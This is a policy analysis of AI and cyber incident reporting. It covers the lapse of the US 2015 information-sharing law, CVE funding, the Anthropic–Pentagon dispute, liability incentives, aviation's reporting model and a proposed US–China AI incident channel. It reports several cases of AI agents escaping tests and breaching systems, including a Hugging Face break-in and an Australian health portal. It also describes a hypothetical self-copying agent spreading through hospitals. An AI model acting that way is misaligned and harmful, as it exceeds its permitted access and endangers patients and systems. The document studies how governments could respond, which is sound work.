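As of 5 December 2026, the law has six days left before it expires. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension and the Senate version does not. On 3 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took the first procedural step toward a package that would fund the government and might carry the defence bill. Senators were still negotiating its text, according to Richman (2026) in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*. If the extension fails, the obstacle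 may shrink in January, because the committee's next chair is Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who co-sponsored Peters's ten-year bill, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

### What happened to sharing during the lapse

In late October 2025, about a month into the first lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency, said that sharing was "holding steady". He credited working relationships built over years, but worried about what would happen once the government shutdown ended and longer talks with suppliers began (The Record, *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*, 2025). A year later, Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association through which companies exchange warnings, had not seen "too much change" either, though he thought the uncertainty had possibly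 put off organisations that were not yet sharing.

SecurityScorecard's *Critical Update* (2026) gave a much worse figure, a fall of about 70 percent in shared warnings, but it cited no source or method, and the company sells protection against the attacks it describes. A drop of that size would also prove little, given the yearly totals for the government's automated sharing system. DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reports those totals up to 2024, when the law was still in force.

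| Year | Warnings and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 150 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 135 |
| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 105 |

Sharing fell by 92 percent between 2021 and 2022 because one federal agency that had supplied about nine million items stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 because one private company joined and supplied more than eight million. A 70 percent fall in late 2025 could therefore mean that hundreds of companies had become afraid to share, or that a single company had changed its settings. Andersen's account is more believable than the vendor's, though he had a reason to sound calm.

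The drop in participation is more worrying than the lapse. Two-thirds of the participants left between 2020 and 2024, while every legal protection was in place, so legal protection is evidently not enough to make companies use a channel. The inspector general blamed the agency's weak recruitment.

The agency kept the automated system running when the law expired, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported. Four days before the expiry, the inspector general found that the agency still had no approved plan for the system, which costs about $1 million a month. Officials said the system's future would depend on resources and their leaders' priorities.

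Staff cuts have done damage that an extension cannot repair. Daniel says that because of lower staffing and budgets, the agency now sends fewer alerts and the government's standards institute adds explanatory detail to only some of the software flaws it catalogues. Companies can still send in warnings, but they get less back, so they have less reason to keep sending them.

The law also does not mention AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025), though Daniel believes its definitions could cover much of what companies need to share. It protects warnings about hacking, so a developer might not be protected when reporting an agent that behaved deceptively without attacking a network. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that industry groups say Gold Eagle, a new Treasury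 clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws with AI, depends on the law's protections. If they are right, another lapse would stop this new channel along with the old ones.

### One contract behind the world's list of software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that software makers, governments and hospitals can be sure they mean the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs it with money from the US cybersecurity agency. eSecurity Planet (2025) reported that in April 2025 Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, warned the programme's board that the funding would expire on 16 April.

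On the night of 15 April, CISA extended MITRE's contract for the CVE program. The $57.8 million agreement already included an option to continue until March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025). Only CISA could decide whether to use that option, as CPO Magazine's *CVE Program Gets Stay of Execution With Last-Minute Contract Extension for MITRE* noted, so MITRE and security teams around the world could only ask for the money.

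On 16 April, some board members announced an alternative they had prepared, a non-profit CVE Foundation to secure the programme's "long-term viability, stability, and independence". The agency publicly confirmed the extension a few hours later, according to ThreatDown, a security company's blog. Luxembourg's computer emergency centre launched a decentralised numbering scheme, and in May the European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own database of flaws. The scare gave governments a reason to want such a database, but a 2022 EU directive had already required it.

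The numbering never stopped, so the scare did little direct harm. But these substitutes are harder to use than a spare phone line. A list of flaws is valuable because everyone uses the same numbers. If three organisations each number the same flaw, a hospital may fix it under one number and keep looking for it under another. A substitute that copies the existing numbers avoids this, but its operators have to agree with the original programme on who issues new ones.

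### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Contracts also give a government a way to punish a company that reports to it. Anthropic had given the US government valuable information in November 2025, when it disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model for an espionage campaign and that the model had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that Anthropic found the campaign through its own monitoring, and sees this as a reason for AI companies and the government to share more information.

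Three months later Anthropic and the Pentagon were openly in dispute. Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. Its terms excluded the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for any lawful purpose. It said that the law and its own policies already restricted both uses, and that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with commercially available data about people, and that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

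On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary could exploit. Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a different law.

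The two sides kept talking about security while they fought in court. On 7 April, the day before the appeals court's decision, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from general release because of its hacking ability. It said it was discussing the model with US officials. Ten days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and both sides called the meeting productive.

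This is encouraging but limited evidence. Anthropic had a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software, so Washington had a strong reason to listen. A smaller developer with an embarrassing incident and a cancelled contract would have less to offer. Publicly known meetings also do not reveal whether anyone at Anthropic hesitated to report something awkward, or whether an official put off a call. The president's order covered the use of Anthropic's products and did not forbid contact, but a cautious official might wonder whether testing a model counted as using it.

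Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was its main negotiator in the dispute. By November he was also vice chair of President Trump's AI task force. At the task force's 12 November meeting, he described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A developer could fairly ask whether the official negotiating its contract would also see its incident reports.

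### Whether lawsuits silence companies

The same problem arises with state governments. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, 118 days after the company published its own account of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had added a great deal of detail in the meantime. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to order changes at the company, and rivals may take the suit as a warning against similar openness.

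CNA reports that OpenAI and other firms disclosed a series of earlier breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The suit cannot explain these delays because they came before it. Fear of lawsuits in general may have contributed, as may fear of bad publicity or failure to notice the breakouts. Bureaucracy Times reports that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, named uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, though this is informed opinion and not a measurement.

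Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer 30 units in lawsuits and lost business, and hiding it costs 50 if someone finds out. The developer gains by reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 60 percent (30 ÷ 50). If legal limits on how others may use the report cut the cost of reporting to 10, the threshold drops to 20 percent. Doubling the cost of concealment to 100 instead lowers it to 30 percent, and doing both lowers it to 10 percent. So liability can encourage early reporting when it falls mainly on concealment, but it discourages reporting when an honest company pays nearly as much as a secretive one.

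### What protected reporting has done for aviation

American aviation has half a century of experience with this trade-off. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

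The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started an incident reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. The FAA pays for the system. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA does not use the reports in enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who files within ten days of an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

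NASA has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year, and has sent out thousands of safety alerts. It says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. These numbers show that people will report their own mistakes to an office they trust. It is not possible to tell from them how many crashes the system prevented, because better aircraft, training and warning equipment improved safety over the same decades. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports may reflect easier filing or pilots seeking protection rather than more danger.

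Removing names would protect AI developers less well than it protects pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so an expert could often guess which one had filed a report. Individual engineers may be a better parallel. NASA takes reports directly from pilots, controllers and mechanics, without going through their employers. An engineer who saw an agent reach the internet in May could have reported it to a similar office even if managers had not yet understood why it mattered.

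### Remedies and the case against them

Congress could make the 2015 law permanent, which would remove the expiry dates that Paul has used. The Congressional Research Service lists an indefinite extension among the options. The argument against permanence is that an expiry date forces lawmakers to revisit a law, and this one needs attention because it predates generative AI. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal that leaves time to rewrite the definitions. Congress could also make the legal protections permanent and schedule a review that would not end them. Permanence alone would not fund any staff. The House's provision goes further on this point. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that it would also require the government to maintain its ability to share warnings in real time.

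The CVE programme would have been less vulnerable to losing its government contract if it had had several funders. If three governments each paid a third, the loss of one would leave the programme with less money but still running. But each funder might rely on the others to pay, or want a say in return for its money. Software makers are the most obvious private funders, and they have an interest in which of their own flaws receive a number. Funding from several governments, with a published limit on each share, reduces the risk of such influence but takes years to negotiate.

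A receiving office that neither buys from developers nor prosecutes them would address the worry about Michael's two roles, and NASA has shown that this arrangement can work. But such an office may lack the expertise and power to act on what it learns. NASA can warn the FAA but cannot ground an aircraft, and an AI office might have to persuade another agency to stop a dangerous test already under way. Separation also offers little protection against a president. The order of 27 February went to every agency, including civilian ones. Congress would have to protect the office by law and give it its own budget and a director whom the president could not dismiss at will, though the courts may not allow that limit on dismissal.

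The most serious objection to limiting the use of reports is that the public has a claim to know what companies have done and to hold them responsible. The 2015 law bars regulators from using shared warnings in enforcement and exempts those warnings from disclosure. If the same rules applied to AI incidents without exceptions, a careless developer could report quickly and then keep victims and voters from learning what happened. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents it would not volunteer. Bonta speaks of 80 known incidents, and the public might learn more about them from a trial than from any confidential portal.

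Aviation's exceptions suggest a reasonable compromise. The protection should cover the report but not the underlying logs, and it should not apply to crimes, deliberate concealment or incidents that injure people. The receiving office should promptly notify identifiable victims and publish regular accounts with sensitive technical details removed. Companies would get less protection than they want, and some would still not report. Broader protection would probably bring in more reports, but the public would have to trust that somebody was acting on them.

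Sending reports to more than one government protects against all the closures described here, since a lapse in Washington would not stop a notice to Brussels or London. Developers that follow the EU's code already have to report serious incidents to the Commission. Companies reasonably complain about the paperwork, and GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found potentially duplicative reporting requirements in several American industries before any AI duties were added. The need for secrecy is a harder objection, because every extra recipient of a report about an unfixed flaw could leak it, and an agency that defends networks may work alongside one that attacks them. Developers could send several governments the same short notice, saying what happened and whether it was under control, and give the technical details to only one of them until the flaw was fixed. If that government stopped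 answering, the others would at least know about the incident.

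## The US–China channel for AI incidents

Developers in the United States and China build the world's most capable AI models, and an incident that begins in one country can cause damage in the other. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about such incidents. By early December neither had announced that the channel was working, or said who would run it or which events should prompt a message. Most of the decisions that determine how easily one side could close it have yet to be made.

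### From Geneva to the White House

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's 2026 Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion turned to politics and trade. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

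MacCarthy and Schonander trace the resumption of talks to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model worried Chinese specialists, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a dialogue between the two governments, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took 18 weeks to begin.

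Bessent leads the trade negotiations with China, and researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai noted a Reuters report that the two countries' trade teams were now coordinating AI matters as well. They saw this as practical because those teams already meet often. It also means that a tariff dispute could close both channels, since a government that broke off trade talks would be cutting off contact with the people who handle AI. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

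On 20 September Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The next day he told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to set up an "incident line". According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he said they still had to agree on "what the leading AI dangers are", and gave uncontrollable agents and non-state actors as examples.

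The White House announced the agreement on the evening of 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the announcement, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had already "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with its next exchange due "by November 2026", but had only "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

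The next day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs included the dialogue and the channel in its own list of results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI".

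The two governments use different names for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. Wang and Xi still say "AI", at least in English versions of their remarks. The difference could matter if it affected how an incident is defined. An official who did not want to send a notice could argue that a channel for superintelligence covers only the most advanced models, even though criminals could also use an older model to shut down a power station.

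### Whether the November exchange took place

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the new dialogue, meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. He also confirmed that they had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

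Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency's account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). At a summit session the same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. The words attributed to Xi do not mention the military, so the claim of an agreement on military decisions comes from the American account.

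Whether the promised exchange happened depends on what the White House meant by it. The Korea Times took it to be the presidents' own meeting, and in that sense it happened, since they talked about AI. But the purposes Bessent had described, such as comparing test methods, need specialists and more than part of an hour. Neither government has announced a separate session of officials or reported progress on the channel, although Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report from the day of the meeting, expected the channel's details to be settled within days.

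The two governments would probably have announced a finished channel, since they promptly publicised their other summit results, including the first meeting of a new trade board. Officials may still have met or even tested a link without saying so. The next opportunity is the leaders' meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What is still undefined

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Those questions are still open.

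| Question | What officials have said in public | What they have not settled in public |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Incidents that could threaten national security; "serious incidents" | How much harm, whether near misses count, whose models count |
| Operators | Nothing | Which agencies, at what rank, with what technical staff |
| Reply time | Nothing | How soon a side must confirm receipt or answer |
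| Company reports | Bessent holds developers responsible for their agents | How a developer's warning reaches the channel, and how soon |
| After an alert | Nothing | Whether the two sides consult, share technical data or review the case |

EconoTimes reports that Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. If the final text follows that formula, a government could send a notice only once it knew the model was its own, and many dangerous incidents will begin before anyone knows whose model is involved.

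The threshold for using the channel matters as much. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally knocking out a hospital. If the break-in at Hugging Face had hit a Chinese platform instead, it would have met Triolo's standard but might not have met Chan's. VOA also reports that, according to the Australian authorities, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, and the target could have been a Chinese portal.

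Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their leading companies report serious incidents. American rules on this are patchy, as California and New York show, and Karson and Koh call both countries' reporting systems underdeveloped. Karson and Koh would start building the channel anyway, because AI is developing faster than those systems. An imperfect channel could still carry news of harm that victims can see, but it would do much less for incidents that only the developer knows about.

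### Designs on offer

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research organisation, has published two of the more detailed designs for a channel. One, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue modelled on the two militaries' 1998 maritime agreement. The two governments would use it to develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity staff and people from industry. Existing military channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

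Karson and Koh propose a voluntary, civilian notification line limited to technical facts, with no enforceable commitments and no arguments about blame. The American end would be in the State Department, which already runs the nuclear notification centre, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would supply the expertise. The Chinese end would be in the foreign ministry or the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Three tiers would set when the two sides use the line and how it works in each case. The proposal builds on a distinction drawn by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

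MacCarthy and Schonander propose a more modest arrangement, in which specialists from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, without bargaining. Each side would adopt the safety measures it thought sensible, whatever the other side did. Export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. They mention only briefly that the two sides might promise to contact each other about urgent events between meetings.

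| Design | What passes through it | How one side could stop it | Main strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing dialogue (Godek and Elmgren) | Definitions, routine information, reviews of past incidents | Cancel meetings or dispute the agenda | Settles the terms before a crisis |
| Notification line (Karson and Koh) | Short technical notices | Send nothing, or leave notices unanswered | Quick, and needs little agreement |
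| Technical exchange (MacCarthy and Schonander) | Test methods and safety practices | Send officials who cannot discuss them | Offers little to bargain over |

The two IAPS proposals, both co-written by Karson Elmgren, complement each other. The US and China need to agree on what counts as an incident before a duty officer can report one, and they should do that in the dialogue. But the line should not depend on the dialogue continuing. China stayed away from the maritime meetings for 20 months after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and a line that needed a yearly meeting to renew its staff list or definitions would have become outdated during that time. The two governments could avoid this by keeping the agreed definitions in force until both accept new ones.

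Because the notification line is voluntary, governments can accept it easily but can also easily close it. A government that never sends a notice breaks no promise, and the other side cannot tell whether there were no incidents or whether they went unreported. Karson and Koh want regular exchanges in ordinary times, which would at least reveal when one side had stopped communicating entirely. The earlier cases suggest that regular exchanges protect a channel only if the side tempted to close it needs the messages. AI-enabled fraud would be a sensible subject, because police in both countries want to catch the people behind it. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, includes it among the high-risk issues suitable for cooperation.

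Karson and Koh suggest that the Cyberspace Administration, as the Chinese host, could pass a notice to technical staff without first sending it up the political chain. That would address one of the main reasons calls to China have gone unanswered. But the agency is close to the senior leadership, and its officials might be just as reluctant as defence ministry officers to speak to Americans before the leaders had decided what to think. A written rule that lets duty staff confirm receipt of a notice would help, whichever agency is chosen.

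### What Chinese experts ask for

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects views published around the May summit. Cai sets out three principles, starting with reciprocity. She says the two sides should exchange information on incidents, testing methods and deepfake detection, but that China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She would limit the agenda to high-risk issues, so that safety does not become a reason for restricting open-source models or scientific exchange. She also wants other countries, including developing ones, to take part in AI governance.

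Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing calls a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and prefers working together in narrow areas where both sides clearly share a risk. Her list includes joint or parallel exercises and a communication mechanism for AI incidents. She warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, which is similar to Bessent's worry about misunderstanding.

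Other Chinese commentators doubt Washington's motives. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July some of them, along with state media, argued that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected tighter American controls anyway. Wang Yi's definition of reciprocity is also hard to meet. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports him saying that it means neither country stands above the other and each side's concerns receive equal treatment. Washington openly wants to stay ahead in AI and restricts sales of advanced chips to China to do so.

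The condition about one-sided rules could cause trouble over the list of incident types. Karson and Koh suggest drawing on existing classifications, including one from the OECD, to which China does not belong, and one from a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why American categories should decide what China reports. China could contribute material of its own, since its 2025 national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

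The two governments could get around this by each writing its own list and adopting the items that appear on both, leaving the disputed categories for later. The overlap would probably be substantial. Bessent has named uncontrollable agents and hackers outside government control, while Cai has named cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure.

### The British call for hotlines

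On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told a conference in Doha that the West and China "can agree on crisis hotlines and incident reporting", along with testing and human control. *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger* reports that she also called the point when AI models improve themselves "imminent". In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, she speaks favourably of "quiet channels" with adversaries, who she says are often just as concerned about the changes under way.

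She did not say who would run such hotlines. MI6 would be a poor choice, because Beijing would assume that anything it sent might help British spies. A civilian line could build on the AI dialogue that China and Britain have already held, which China's foreign ministry co-chaired.

A line between London and Beijing would be most useful as a backup. It would not depend on the American and Chinese trade teams, so it could survive a quarrel over tariffs. Its weakness is that Britain would often learn about a problem from American companies or from Washington, because those companies own most of the Western models that might cause an incident. Beijing might also regard Britain, a close American ally, as Washington's messenger, though Iran accepted messages through Qatar despite the American base there.

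### An agent in the hospitals

Suppose that at 6 a.m. in Washington and 7 p.m. in Beijing, on a Monday in January, hospitals in Ohio and Sichuan begin to lose the software they use to order medicines. An AI agent has entered their systems through a flaw in a widely used server program and is copying itself to new machines. An American company may have lost control of it during a test, criminals may have built it on a Chinese model that anyone can download, or one of the governments may have made it.

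Each government needs the other because each may suspect the other of an attack and each has only part of the evidence. The Ohio logs might show which servers send the agent its instructions, and a technician in Sichuan might have found a way to stop it from spreading.

Hospital staff will probably assume at first that criminals have attacked them for ransom, as often happens. They may tell only their software supplier, which may prefer to fix the problem quietly. The hospitals and the supplier can therefore stop the message. A national duty to report when a hospital loses a vital system would help, provided that it applies whatever the cause, so that staff don't have to establish that an AI agent is involved.

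If a developer lost control of the agent, its engineers might have the best evidence without realizing it, as happened at OpenAI in July. A developer that does know may want its lawyers to review the case first. If the trigger for a notice is harm, a government can send one without waiting for the developer to notice the problem or for its lawyers to finish. Making ownership of the model the trigger would prevent both governments from sending a notice, because neither could tell whose agent it was.

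By the afternoon in Washington, the government has reports from several hospitals. The health department wants to ask the Chinese what they are seeing. An intelligence agency objects that a notice would reveal how much American analysts have detected, and perhaps warn the attacker. A White House adviser worries about seeming to ask Beijing for help. Any of them may be able to delay the message. Such a delay is realistic, since American agencies have reportedly also disagreed over the military crisis memorandum with China. Leaders can reduce this risk by approving a form in advance and letting a duty officer send it when listed events occur, informing the other departments at the same time.

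The form could be short, with fields for the type of system affected, the number of sites, when the incident started, whether it is still spreading, and whether the sender has found a way to stop it. Answers chosen from a numbered list would need no translation. The form could end with a statement that the notice neither accuses anyone nor admits responsibility.

It is now the early hours of Tuesday in Beijing, and the duty officer there can stop the message. Without instructions, the officer's safest choice is to wait until morning for a superior. An automatic receipt would help, as would a list of approved replies such as "we are seeing the same", "we are not seeing this" or "we are checking".

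China's leaders might not want to admit that their hospitals are failing, and they can order the officer to say nothing more. But Beijing could also have sent the first notice. If each government independently has a 40 percent chance of sending a notice within a day, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.6²). A reply that only confirms the same problem reveals less than a first notice would.

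The table compares two ways the first day or days of an AI incident might go. In the slow case, the reporting time matches California's deadline for imminent danger, the time to receipt matches the American ambassador's wait after the 2001 aircraft collision, and the reply time matches the limit on the defence telephone link. The other figures are invented.

| Stage | Without agreed procedures | With agreed procedures |
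|---|---|---|
| Reports reach a government | 24 hours | 4 hours |
| The government decides to send a notice | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| The other side confirms receipt | 12 hours | Seconds |
| The other side replies with useful facts | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| Total | 84 hours | 11 hours |
| Hospitals affected, at two more an hour | 168 | 22 |

There would be a saving only if the reply helped to stop the agent. Both governments would also be working on the problem separately and might solve it sooner. Reassurance is harder to measure but could matter more, because 84 hours is a long time for each of two nuclear powers to wonder whether the other is attacking its hospitals.

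If Beijing did not reply, Washington could try London or another host. It could also ask the software supplier to warn all its customers, in both China and the United States. That would spread the practical advice without either government's agreement, but it would do nothing to show that Washington was not behind the agent.

Suppose investigators find after a week that the agent escaped from an American developer's test. The developer faces lawsuits, and the US government has to decide whether to tell China. China demanded an apology after the 2001 collision, so US officials would expect an admission to lead to demands. The post-incident review that Godek and Elmgren propose would give them a regular occasion to tell China, with technical staff present. The review would be easier to use if both governments had already reported some smaller incidents through it.

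### Attribution

Karson and Koh would keep blame out of the channel and handle hostile acts elsewhere once a government has traced them to a state. The rule is sensible, but investigators may need days or weeks to trace an agent. In that time, a government that already suspects its rival may decide the case belongs elsewhere and send nothing through the channel. The two governments could agree to treat an incident of unknown origin as a shared problem until one tells the other that it no longer does.

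Such a rule could protect an attacker. A government could release an agent against the other's hospitals, send a notice describing the attack as an accident, and get the benefit of the doubt. The facts in the notice would make this harder, because the recipient can look for the listed server addresses in its own logs and test whether the suggested remedy stops the agent. The attacker would have to either end its own attack with a working remedy or expose itself by sending a false one.

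Even good technical evidence might point to the wrong country. Anyone can download and modify many Chinese models without the developer's knowledge, so an agent built on one could belong to a criminal in a third country. A model trained on another model's answers can also pick up its habits, so an agent that writes like an American model might run on a Chinese one. Asking senders to name the model in the first notice would make such mistakes more likely.

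### Secrecy about what the models can do

If the agent came from an unreleased American model, China could learn how capable that model was from a full description of what the agent did. Trump has made clear that he does not want to share America's technological lead, and Chinese officials are also habitually secretive about capabilities. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but he told VOA that its durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information.

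The two sides could protect most of it by sending what the recipient needs to act and leaving out how the agent works. In the hospital case, this would mean sending the addresses to block and the server program to disconnect. But a skilled analyst who knows which program to disconnect knows where to look for the flaw, and AI tools can now find such flaws quickly. Washington would have to accept some risk that China's hackers learn about the flaw before every American hospital has repaired it. With hospitals failing by the hour, that risk seems worth accepting. For a near miss, the sender could wait until a repair is available.

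### Accusations of copying

On 8 September, less than two weeks before Washington proposed the channel, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a practice called distillation. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times.

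The dispute gives American developers a reason to keep their reports out of the channel. A company that believes China condones the copying of its models will not want the US government to pass on details of how one of them failed. Developers would be more willing to share reports if the law let them mark which parts could go abroad and required the government to consult them before sending any other part.

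The other danger is that American officials use the channel to complain about distillation. This copying continues week after week and threatens nobody's life, so it does not need an urgent line. If half the notices were complaints about it, the Chinese officers would soon treat them all as political. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects distillation to come up in later meetings of the dialogue, which would be a better place for it. Since the trade teams handle both subjects, the line would need separate staff to keep them apart.

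The theft of a dangerous model's weights would threaten both countries if criminals obtained them. It is also one of the cases in which Washington would be most tempted to say nothing, because Chinese hackers would be among the first suspects. Washington could avoid making an accusation by sending only a digital fingerprint of the stolen file, a short code that anyone can compute from a copy but that reveals nothing about the contents. Beijing could then search Chinese hosting sites for the file. This would catch only unaltered copies, since changing a single number in the file produces a different fingerprint.
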